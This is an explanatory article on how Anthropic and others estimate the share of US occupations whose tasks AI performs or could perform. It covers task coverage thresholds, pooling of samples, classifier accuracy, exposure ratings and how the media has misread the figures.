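# The Share of US Jobs Whose Tasks AI Can Do, and What It Means for Employment

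## What the one-third and one-half figures say

Economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work usually split each occupation into tasks, ask which of those tasks AI can do or is already doing, and try to work out what happens to the workers. The most quoted figures of this kind come from Anthropic, the company that makes and sells the AI system Claude. Its researchers matched conversations with Claude to an official US list of work tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 covered at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. A year later, Anthropic's report *Economic primitives* (2026) put the share at 49%, based on pooled samples up to November 2025.

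Both figures count occupations, so an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with a few million. An occupation is included once a quarter of its tasks appear in conversations. The other three-quarters may remain entirely human work, so the 49% does not mean that AI could take over half of all jobs. In the first data set, Handa and colleagues found that only about 11% of occupations had at least half their tasks covered, and about 4% had at least three-quarters covered. The 49% also does not mean that half of workers use AI, since Anthropic counted tasks, not workers. Neither figure measures job losses, because both come from chat transcripts that nobody matched to payrolls.

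### Occupations as bundles of tasks

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, covers around 800 occupations and contains nearly 20,000 task statements. Treating a job as a set of tasks is useful because a machine usually takes over only part of a job, and what remains may be trivial or most of the work.

Data entry keyers, the clerks who copy information from documents into databases, show how much depends on which part of a job AI can do. The tasks on O*NET OnLine's *Data Entry Keyers* page include reading documents such as checks and bills and typing in their contents, comparing entries with the originals, correcting errors, and storing the finished paperwork. Anthropic found Claude in use for only two of the occupation's nine tasks. That is 22%, so on that count keyers fall just short of the one-quarter line and would not be in the 49%. But one of the two tasks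 is the reading and typing, which fills most of a keyer's day, and Claude has a high success rate at it. Keyers rank near the top on Anthropic's measure of effective AI coverage, which weights each task by time, frequency and success rate to calculate the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully.

Physical therapists did count toward the original 36%, because people used Claude for a quarter of their tasks. Those tasks were research and patient education, and Handa and colleagues saw no use of Claude for hands-on treatment. The threshold therefore includes an occupation even though AI has barely been used for its main work, and it can exclude others whose main work AI does well.

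### Exposure and use

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Researchers estimate it by rating task descriptions, often using a set of ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023. They rated whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, could make each task at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software. According to an Anthropic study of labor market impacts, about 90% of the task content of office and administrative jobs, which include data entry, is exposed by these ratings.

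Exposure can differ widely from use, which is what people have actually done with AI. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. A language model could probably speed up this task, but a law may require a person to sign off, the pharmacy's software may not connect to an AI system, or someone may have to check every output. In a review of recent research, the think tank Brookings noted that many occupations rank differently on exposure than on use, with several clerical ones ranking high on exposure and low on use.

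"Use" can refer to two quantities. Task coverage, on which the 36% and 49% figures are based, is the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in records of AI use. The adoption rate is the share of workers in an occupation, or of workers who do a given task, who say they use AI for that work. An occupation's tasks can be covered even if nobody in the occupation uses AI, because Anthropic's method assigns a conversation to a task by its content, without knowing the user's job. Handa and colleagues give the example of questions about nutrition, some of which come from dietitians and others from people who want advice about their own diet. Someone who photographs a drawer of receipts and asks Claude for a spreadsheet has also done a data entry keyer's task. In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer site were personal, according to *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026).

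Measuring how many workers use AI requires surveying them, which Gallup does regularly. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, 53% of US employees in August 2026 used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The 53% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 49%, because it is a share of employees and the 49% is a share of occupations. The people whose conversations Anthropic studied are also unrepresentative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) calculated in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment.

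### Automation and augmentation

AI automates a task when it does the task in place of a person, and augments it when it helps a person who goes on doing the task. For example, a data entry keyer automates typing by giving Claude scanned invoices and getting back a finished table, and augments it by typing the entries and asking Claude to look for mistakes.

Anthropic's researchers use the same two words more narrowly, to classify conversations. They label a conversation as automation when the user hands over the task with little further input, and as augmentation when the user goes back and forth with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check work. The label does not show who would have done the work otherwise, or whether anyone would have. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that users may rework an answer outside the chat, in which case a conversation that looks like automation was really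 assistance.

How well the label fits the workplace also varies by occupation. Anthropic thinks Claude probably replaces work that data entry clerks used to do by hand. It is much less sure about a conversation that its method matches to a teacher's task of giving a lecture, because the teacher still has to spend the same hour teaching the class.

### Employment and unemployment

Employment is the number of people who have a job, in the whole economy or in one occupation. Unemployment is the number who are looking for a job and don't have one. The two do not have to move together. Suppose a firm has ten keyers, gives the routine typing to an AI system, and does not replace the three who retire that year. Employment in the occupation falls by three, but unemployment may not rise, because the retirees are not looking for work and the people the firm would have hired may have found other jobs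 or stayed in school.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, and Brookings warns that companies have reasons to credit AI for staffing decisions they would have made anyway. Slower hiring is hard to see in unemployment statistics, especially when it affects young people. Anthropic's labor market study uses a US household survey that asks unemployed people about their previous occupation, and many people looking for a first job have none to report. Others stop looking and are no longer counted as unemployed.

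### From a task to a job

Between "AI can do this" and "fewer people work here" lie four links:

1. AI can do a task.
2. People use it for the task.
3. It replaces them in the task or assists them with it.
4. Employers change how many people they employ.

Evidence about what AI can do comes from ratings and tests, evidence about its use from chat records and surveys, and evidence about employment from payrolls and household surveys. Replacement is the hardest to observe because it requires knowing what would have happened without AI. AI can be capable of a task without being used for it, be used without replacing workers, and replace some workers without reducing total employment, so a figure for one of these steps cannot be used as a figure for the next.

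People don't always use AI for tasks it can do, as the drug refills show. But when they do use it for a task, it is probably of some help. Anthropic's labor market study found that 97% of observed Claude use fell on tasks that the 2023 ratings had marked as feasible for a language model, with or without extra software.

The inference from use to replacement is weaker, and the way the headline figure was constructed weakens it further. Handa and colleagues left out business customers, including those who connect Claude directly to their own software, and the coverage figures in the January 2026 report also rest on Claude's consumer site. But a firm that wants to stop paying people to type invoices would probably build the AI into its invoicing system rather than use a chat window, and the workers it replaced would generate no conversations. Yin and Ogut similarly argue that chat records in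 general provide more information about how AI helps its users than about workers it has replaced. The 49% may therefore miss the cases that matter most for employment while including many that matter little.

Replacing people in a task also doesn't determine how many people an employer wants. If AI did the typing, our firm could cut its keyers or move them to checking errors. Cheaper data entry might also lead its clients to send more documents, which would increase the work left for people. A Gallup survey from February 2026 hints that the effect can go either way. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that employees of organizations that had adopted AI were more likely than others to see their employer expanding its workforce, and also more likely to see it shrinking.

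Even where a decline is expected, AI may not be the cause. The *Data Entry Keyers* page on My Next Move, the US government's career site, gives the job a below-average outlook. AI taking over the typing could explain that, but office software could explain it equally well, since it was reducing the need for typists long before chatbots could do the work.

### How the wording slipped

Some of the confusion comes from the word "jobs". Handa and colleagues wrote about occupations, but Anthropic's January 2026 report stated that 49% of "jobs" had seen AI used for a quarter of their tasks. In ordinary English a job is a post that one person holds, so a reader could mistake half of the occupations on a list for half of the country's workers. eWeek's *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy* went further with the earlier figure and reported that 36% of users use AI in at least a quarter of their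 tasks, although Anthropic had not calculated anything per user.

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* presented a finding about use as one about capability. It reported that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" for at least a quarter of their tasks, whereas Anthropic had found that people did use it for them. The 49% figure is much too low as an estimate of what AI can do, because many feasible tasks have never appeared in Claude's records. It is probably too high as an estimate of how far AI has entered working life, because it counts anyone's conversations, including those of people who have never worked in the occupation. The wording in the article's correction note, "jobs using AI", is closer to what Anthropic measured.

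The same article opened by concluding that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs "instead of putting people out of work". Its evidence was that 52% of conversations on Claude's consumer site counted as augmentation and 45% as automation. But that split can't show whether people are keeping or losing their jobs, and neither can the rise from 36% to 49%. Readers tend to question the reassuring misreading less than the alarming one.

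Gallup's page has its own 49% figure, the share of US employees who said in August 2026 that their organization had integrated AI tools. A few lines later, the page describes this as 49% of US organizations, which is a different measure. The share of organizations could be a good deal smaller, because large employers have many employees to answer the survey and are also among the most likely to adopt AI.

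## How the share of jobs is computed and why it rose

The 36% and 49% figures belong to the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The method comes from the first paper in the series and has five steps:

1. Take about a million conversations from one week on Claude's consumer site.
2. Have Claude screen out conversations that have nothing to do with any occupation's work.
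3. Have Claude match each remaining conversation to the O*NET task that fits it best.
4. Keep only the tasks that drew at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.
5. Work out what share of each occupation's tasks is left, and count the occupations where it is at least 25%.

### From a conversation to a covered task

Handa and colleagues took their task counts from a single week, December 16–23, 2024. They used the paper's January data for other analyses, such as which skills Claude showed. Their screening question asked only whether a conversation "possibly" involved an occupational task. They found that 23% of the conversations that passed were not work, but kept them because most still resembled some occupation's tasks.

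Claude matches each conversation to one of 19,530 O*NET task descriptions. That is too many for it to read at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. Software grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and Claude wrote broader headings above the groups, with 474 in the middle layer and 12 at the top. For each conversation, Claude picks one of the 12, then a heading beneath it, and finally a task. A request to turn a drawer of receipts into a spreadsheet might go to business and finance, then to record-keeping, then to the keyers' task of typing in documents. A wrong choice near the top rules out the right task further down. Claude also picks only one task even when several fit, though the researchers got similar results when they allowed up to three.

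Anthropic set the minimum of 15 conversations to protect privacy, so that nobody could trace a published task to one or two users. The minimum also removes some noise, but it is a very low bar for measuring use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), the January report with the 49% figure, found that 6% of conversations in November 2025 were about modifying software to correct errors, or about 60,000 in a sample of a million. A task with 15 conversations counts just as much toward an occupation's share.

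Tasks also count equally whether they take five minutes a month or most of the day, a weakness that Anthropic later tried to fix with effective AI coverage. The share of jobs depends on the one-quarter threshold too. In the first sample, Handa and colleagues found that 57% of occupations had at least a tenth of their tasks covered, but only 4% had at least three-quarters covered. Marketing managers had 50% covered, because people used Claude for market research and strategy but not for coordinating trade shows. Foreign language and literature teachers had 75% covered, including planning courses but not keeping student records.

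Handa and colleagues don't mention weighting occupations by employment, although they use employment figures elsewhere, for example to compare the mix of conversations with the mix of the US workforce. Some of their comparisons treat a share of occupations as a share of workers. They took the 36% as a sign that AI had spread across a substantial part of the workforce, and they compared their 57% with a forecast by Eloundou and colleagues that 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Because the 57% is a share of occupations, the gap between the two numbers can't show how far use lags behind the forecast.

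Weighting could raise or lower the figure. Some very large occupations, such as those in food preparation, hardly appear in Claude's records and would pull it down, while large office occupations might pull it up.

### One sample against four

Appel and colleagues reached 49% by "combining across reports". Theirs was the fourth report, so the rise from 36% to 49% compares one sample with four samples combined. Anthropic then added conversations from February 5–12, 2026, and the "cumulative estimate barely changed", staying at about 49%. This was still the latest figure in mid-November 2026. The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 report gives no new one, and the index's online dashboard still listed June 26 as the date of its last update.

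Anthropic does not say how it combines the samples. Its privacy filter removes any task with fewer than 15 conversations, so the researchers probably can't add eight conversations from August to nine from November and count the task as covered. They can instead merge the lists of tasks that reached 15 conversations in each sample. Anthropic noted in its February report that almost all the tasks in the new sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample, which is consistent with merging the lists.

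If so, a task that meets the threshold once stays counted, and the share of occupations would not fall even if people later stopped using Claude for that task. Unless Anthropic changes the list of tasks or reclassifies old conversations, the combined figure can only rise or stay the same. "Barely changed" in February 2026 is therefore about the weakest result this method could have produced.

### How pooling raises the figure without any change in use

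Suppose people bring some task to Claude at a constant rate of 12 times per million conversations. A sample of a million conversations will rarely contain exactly 12 of them. If the conversations are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs in a large number of tries. The chance of finding exactly *k* conversations is e⁻¹² × 12ᵏ / *k*!, and adding up the chances for 15 and above gives 23%.

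In a single sample, then, the task will probably miss the bar and count as unused. The chance that it misses in four samples running is 0.772⁴, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that it passes at least once and gets onto the combined list. The same calculation for other tasks gives:

| Conversations expected per sample | Chance of passing in one sample | Chance of passing in at least one of four |
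|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 8% | 29% |
| 12 | 23% | 64% |
| 15 | 53% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99% |

Pooling matters most for tasks that people bring up about 10 to 15 times per million conversations. It does little for tasks well below that range, and tasks well above it would have passed without pooling.

The effect on an occupation can be larger than these numbers suggest. Suppose an occupation has 20 listed tasks and counts if at least five of them pass. People bring four of the tasks to Claude all the time and three others at a rate of 12 per million. The occupation then counts if any one of those three passes, which happens 54% of the time with one sample and 96% of the time with four.

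How much of the rise this explains depends on how many tasks are near the threshold, and probably many are. Appel and colleagues report that use follows a power law, with a few tasks accounting for much of the traffic and a very long list of others coming up rarely. The same problem affected their estimate of how much AI could add to US productivity growth. They got 1.8 percentage points a year by counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations per million, but would have got roughly 5 if they had counted every task with at least 15. They called this increase mechanical because it came from including a much larger set of tasks.

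### Whether use itself spread

Some of the rise may well be real. Users in December 2024 had models such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by November 2025 Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5. Between August and November 2025 it also introduced file creation, memory across conversations, and Skills, which let users customize Claude for particular workflows. People who can get a finished file from Claude have more reason to use it for office work. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that use was changing alongside better models, new features and a broader base of consumers.

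More users alone do not raise the figure. Anthropic samples about a million conversations however many take place, so if traffic doubled but the mix of requests stayed the same, each task's expected count in the sample would not change. The figure rises only if conversations spread to tasks that people had rarely brought to Claude.

The evidence that conversations spread across more tasks is mixed. Appel and colleagues found that educational tasks grew from 9% of conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November, while computer and mathematical tasks fell from a peak of 40% in March to 34%. A shift away from coding should put more conversations into other occupations' tasks. But the ten most common tasks grew from 21% to 24% of conversations over the same period, so by that measure use became slightly more concentrated.

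By February 2026 use had become less concentrated, with the top ten tasks down to 19% of conversations as people asked more about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. Combined coverage hardly changed over this period, but it had risen earlier, while use was becoming more concentrated. This is not what one would expect if a wider range of uses were driving coverage. The evidence is far from conclusive, though, because coverage depends on rare tasks, and the share of the ten most common tasks is a poor guide to those.

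The number of tasks in each sample also doesn't suggest a large increase, though the counts are too rough to rule out a moderate one. Handa and colleagues found fewer than a fifth of O*NET's tasks in their sample. Appel and colleagues counted "over 3,000" in the November 2025 sample, or around 15%.

Seasonal changes in how people use AI could also add tasks to a pooled list. When Anthropic began to sample conversations continuously in 2026, it found that tax-related requests were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on break. Samples from weeks in different seasons will together include more tasks than a sample from any one of those weeks, even if people do the same things every year.

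The other is the classifier. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to label conversations for its September 2025 report and Sonnet 4.5 for the next one. It says switching models has only modest effects, but pooling would tend to accumulate them. O*NET contains many near-duplicate tasks. Handa and colleagues give the example of one about diagnosing and resolving network problems and another about "initial debugging procedures". If an older model filed a certain kind of request under the first and a newer model files it under the second, a combined list will contain both.

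It would be cleaner to apply the same bar to the November 2025 sample alone and compare the result with the 36%. Appel and colleagues don't give that number in their text, but Anthropic releases data with its reports, so outsiders may be able to calculate it. Without it, nobody can say how much of the 13-point rise comes from pooling and how much from wider use. The evidence above suggests that pooling explains a good part of the rise, possibly most of it.

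### How often the classifier picks the right task

Handa and colleagues checked 150 of Claude's classifications by hand and judged 95% acceptable at the top level of the tree, 91% at the middle level and 86% at the level of individual O*NET tasks. They could only read conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and these may differ from the rest.

Even with an 86% success rate, classification errors could affect the coverage figure, because a task needs only 15 conversations to count. If the 14% error rate held across a million conversations, 140,000 would be assigned to the wrong task. Most would probably go to tasks closely related to popular ones, so they would not create 9,000 spurious entries. But they could create some, and they could also leave a few tasks that people do use Claude for with fewer than 15 conversations.

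A second check was less reassuring. The researchers grouped similar conversations and assigned whole groups to tasks, instead of classifying conversations one at a time. For broad occupational categories, the two methods agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). For individual tasks, the correlation dropped as low as 0.47, and to 0.22 when they compared only the ranking of tasks. They attribute the lower correlations to overlapping task descriptions and to conversations that involve several tasks. The disagreement has little effect on broad statements, such as that people use Claude heavily for coding, but it matters more for the 36% and 49% figures, which depend on exactly which tasks appear.

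Others who have tried to classify at this level of detail have had similar trouble. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studied the tools that AI agents use rather than conversations, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed less than 70% of the time at the more detailed levels of O*NET. It therefore reported results for the broadest task categories and for occupations. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the methods of three companies' studies. Microsoft and OpenAI matched conversations to O*NET's 332 intermediate activities, while Anthropic matched them to individual tasks.

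### Chat records against a survey of workers

Researchers can also ask workers what they use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard, uses a national online survey of about 5,000 adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers named their occupation, saw its ten most important O*NET activities, and marked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. The economists then compared the survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot on how AI use was divided among the 332 intermediate activities.

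The four sources disagreed a great deal. No pair had a correlation above 0.4. The survey's correlation was 0.34 with Claude, 0.11 with ChatGPT and 0.10 with Copilot. The chat records did not agree with one another much better, and Claude and Copilot had a correlation of only 0.08. Each company's records piled up in a different activity:

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers in occupations that list it |
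|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |

The first four columns give shares of all AI use in each source. Over 15% of ChatGPT use was for editing, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as an activity. Far more people than that edit at work, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

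Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because an O*NET task combines a basic activity with its purpose in an occupation, while the classifier usually can identify only the activity. In their example, an economics professor asks for help analyzing data. O*NET would describe this as researching a topic in an area of expertise. Without information about the user's job, a classifier may instead choose a task about analyzing data to identify trends, which O*NET does not list for economics professors. Classifiers therefore assign many different kinds of work to tasks with generic names. The ten most common activities accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat records and 22% in the survey.

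A few very large activities drive the low correlations, so chat records may still be useful. In each comparison with the survey, a single activity accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total squared difference. Rankings of the activities agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.57 between Claude and the survey and 0.62 to 0.69 among the three sets of chat records. When the economists grouped the activities into nine broad categories, the ordinary correlation between Claude and the survey rose from 0.34 to 0.56, though Copilot's stayed near 0.2.

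The survey also has gaps, since it asks about only ten activities per occupation. Part of the disagreement must also come from the companies having different customers, but Bick and colleagues say they can't measure how much. One of them, David Deming, also co-wrote the ChatGPT study they criticize.

They criticized the use of chat records to rank occupations by AI use and did not test the coverage figure itself, but misfiled conversations would affect that figure. If requests from lawyers and researchers are filed under "edit", the tasks of drafting and writing up research may never reach 15 conversations, and those occupations look less covered than they are, while an occupation that does list the generic task is credited with editing done by people in other occupations. The net effect on the 49% is unclear.

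Workers use ChatGPT for some tasks that belong to other occupations. OpenAI's *Work at the frontier* (2026) compared the tasks in a sample of work-related ChatGPT messages with the senders' stated jobs, across eight groups that included engineering, law and sales. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports that almost 17% of more than 800,000 messages matched a task from a different occupation. The share was over 40% after OpenAI removed broadly shared activities such as writing and scheduling.

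OpenAI interprets this as people taking on work outside their own field. That is probably true in some cases, but others could be the kind of misclassification that Bick and colleagues describe.

### One company's users

The conversations come from all over the world, but O*NET lists the tasks of US occupations. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss occupations and tasks that matter elsewhere. Some of the conversations behind the headline 49% took place in India, Japan or South Korea, three of the countries with the most Claude use. A US occupation can therefore count toward the 49% partly because of work that people do abroad.

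Handa and colleagues list several other limitations. A single week of data may not be typical. Claude produced only text at the time, which kept away people who need images, such as fashion designers. The method ignores how hard a request is, so a request for basic omelette instructions counts toward a cook's tasks, and the researchers thought this might lead them to overestimate some kinds of use. O*NET also omits tasks that did not exist at its last revision.

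*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), an independent attempt to repeat the exercise, found that only 0.4% of occupations had at least three-quarters of their tasks covered, compared with Anthropic's 4%. It used about 790,000 English conversations that looked relevant to work from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations gathered by offering people free access. The researchers matched each conversation to as many as three O*NET tasks and adjusted the minimum number of conversations per task because they had fewer than Anthropic.

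The gap is hard to interpret. WildChat includes many conversations with older models such as GPT-3.5, its users differ from Claude's, and the matching method is different. Somerstep and colleagues allowed several tasks per conversation, which should have raised coverage, so the other differences must have lowered it by more than the gap suggests. At a minimum, not every set of chat records would reproduce the 4%, so it is not a stable fact about occupations. Nobody has done the equivalent check on the 49%.

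Anthropic's records are also becoming harder to compare over time. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI", because more of the work now happens in Claude Code and Cowork, where Claude can carry out long tasks with little supervision. It called classifying that work a "moving target". Coding has been moving from the consumer site to the API, which developers use to connect Claude to their own software. There, Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each one as a separate task, so one programming job can be counted under several O*NET tasks.

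The June report also replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling at a higher rate. If Anthropic publishes a new coverage figure from these data and keeps the old minimum of 15 conversations per task, more of the rare tasks will meet the minimum because the sample is larger. To make the new figure comparable with the earlier ones, Anthropic would have to raise the minimum in proportion to the sample or draw a sample of the old size.

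## How much work AI could do

The 49% figure counts tasks that people have already brought to Claude. Estimating how much work AI could do means judging tasks that perhaps nobody has tried to give it. Long before chatbots, economists made similar estimates for offshoring and then for computers, using much the same methods that people now use for AI.

### Offshoring and computers

In 2007 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder went through the list of US occupations and asked whether workers in each one had to be physically close to a particular workplace or customer. If not, someone abroad could in principle do the job. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable. Anthropic's labor market study, which treats this estimate as a cautionary example, notes that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. Blinder had not claimed that firms would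 move all of these jobs abroad.

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked a similar question about computers. Machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt sure about, and a statistical model trained on those labels gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerization. Occupations above 70% counted as high-risk and employed 47% of US workers.

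This method treats each occupation as a single unit, although people with the same job title often do different things. A bookkeeper may spend much of the week talking to clients or chasing missing paperwork. Later researchers therefore looked at the tasks that individual workers do. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, recount that the estimated share of jobs at high risk then fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

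Frey and Osborne thought the change might take a decade or two, and the later end of that period hasn't arrived yet. But US payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 152 million in early 2020. Among the occupations they rated likely to be automated, accountants (94% probability) and heavy-truck drivers (79%) became more numerous over those years, while data entry keyers (99%) became fewer.

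### How Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks

Most current work on theoretical exposure relies on the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth at the University of Pennsylvania. For each of the 19,265 tasks then in O*NET, they rated whether a model could halve the time needed to do the task at the same quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

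They acknowledge that the one-half cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because it was easy to interpret, and set it fairly high because they expected real time savings to fall short of their estimates. Each task got one of three scores:

- **1** if the model alone, used through ChatGPT or a similar interface, would halve the time.
- **0.5** if the model alone would not, but software that someone could build on top of it would.
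- **0** if neither would, or if using the model would make the result worse.

They then combined the task scores into three measures for each occupation:

| Measure | What it counts | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | Only tasks that scored 1 | 14% | 14% |
| β (beta) | Tasks that scored 1 in full, and tasks that scored 0.5 at half weight | 30% | 34% |
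| ζ (zeta) | Both kinds of task in full | 46% | 55% |

Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks. The model alone could halve the time for two of them, and could do the same for four more only with extra software. Then α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%, so more than half of the occupation is exposed only under ζ.

Eloundou and colleagues based their best-known results on β, including the forecast that 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. By the same measure, about 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. These figures are easy to misread because an occupation can reach 50% on β if a chatbot alone could speed up half of its tasks, or if AI could speed up all of them but only with additional software that perhaps nobody had written in 2023.

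The estimates are much higher when they include software as well as the model itself. The model alone could halve the time for about 15% of all tasks, and adding software raised this to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. In a later version for the journal *Science*, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, the same researchers estimated that language models alone could affect over half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs, or in just over 46% of jobs once they included current and likely future software.

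Exposure tended to rise with pay, the opposite of what many people expected from earlier automation, and it was low for manual work. Jobs that require writing and programming scored high, and the human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest α of any occupation. The researchers say they measured potential impact without distinguishing between a model that helps a translator and one that replaces them.

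### Who the raters were

The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators whom OpenAI already employed to review its models' output. They knew what language models could do, but not necessarily what work the rated occupations involve. They mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general than tasks, and often did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, the activity "executing financial transactions" covers both cashing checks for casino patrons and emailing order confirmations to online customers, though a chatbot is much more useful for the second.

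An early version of GPT-4 rated the tasks separately, using instructions that the researchers had adjusted slightly to bring its answers closer to human ones. It agreed with the humans 81% of the time on whether the model alone could halve the time for a task. But the humans and GPT-4 each answered "no" for about 85% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had given out their answers at random in those proportions. The correlation between their scores was only 0.22.

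Human and machine ratings agreed much better on which tasks AI might speed up with added software than on which ones a chatbot alone could already speed up. With software included, the agreement rate was again about 82%, but random answers would have produced only about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. The ratings tended to differ on tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings, or where a rule or norm calls for human judgment.

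Relying on lists of tasks can also distort the estimates. Eloundou and colleagues note that barbers had fairly high exposure because the calculation ignored how important each task is to the job. They also concede that most of their analysis fails if a list of tasks is not a valid description of how people work.

### Scores from 2023 in 2026

The human raters had access to ChatGPT models from the GPT-3.5 family. ζ has probably held up better than α because the 0.5 score already allowed for software that did not exist yet. But the raters were imagining tools built around a 2023 chatbot, and today's agents can work through long projects with little supervision.

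The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now sorts occupations into four levels of AI exposure, from low to very high, partly using the old scores. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from August 2026, BLS combined three theoretical measures with two based on records of AI use. It acknowledges that the theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

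Three of the five inputs to the categories depend on Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 test. The first is the 2023 measure itself. The second, another theoretical measure, applies the same framework with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rater. The third is Anthropic's observed exposure, one of the two usage measures, which counts a task only if the 2023 ratings marked it as feasible.

The BLS categories are also relative. The agency converted each measure into a ranking of occupations, so the categories would not change if AI became much better at every occupation's work by a similar amount.

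In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) repeated the earlier test on newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, using the same task descriptions. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. The share of occupations rated as high risk was 3% with one model and 51% with another.

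Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-5 rated jobs as about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. For economists, exposure rose from 10% to just over 50%, and Claude put it at 80%. Some of the increase may reflect better AI, which should raise the scores. But progress in AI can't explain why Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, both recent models rating the same technology, were at opposite ends of the range.

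A more likely explanation is that the models interpret the question differently. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, and Gemini rated them very low. The 2023 test does not settle, for example, whether using AI to write the shift schedule and draft the performance reviews halves the time needed to supervise the shift. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

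Exposure measures can also agree less than their overall correlation suggests. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its scores have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 β scores, but this falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when physical tasks are screened out. Most of the agreement came from both measures giving low scores to work done by hand. The claim that office work is more exposed to AI than roofing is therefore well supported, but a ranking of one office job above another is not.

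Dominski and Lee (2025) tried to measure how an occupation's exposure changes as AI advances, rather than treating it as fixed. They had ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate tasks for five stages of AI, from traditional machine learning to agents, so the measure still depends on language models' ratings.

### From 12% to 57%

Two estimates from the autumn of 2025 differ widely. In *The Iceberg Index*, a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory with several state partners, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI is technically able to do work worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) of the McKinsey Global Institute estimate that it could do work that takes up 57% of US work hours. The institute is the research arm of a consultancy that advises companies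 on adopting such technology.

Chopra and colleagues began with a catalog of over 13,000 AI tools, drawn from directories of software already available to developers and businesses. A language model inferred from each tool's description which skills the tool could perform, and people reviewed the results. The researchers counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use existing tools for the relevant tasks. They then weighted each occupation's skills by importance and wages.

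They left out robots and assumed that a tool that performs a skill in one occupation can perform it in others. They call the result a maximum in one place and conservative in another. Both descriptions are partly right, because assuming that tools transfer between occupations raises the figure, while counting only existing tools lowers it.

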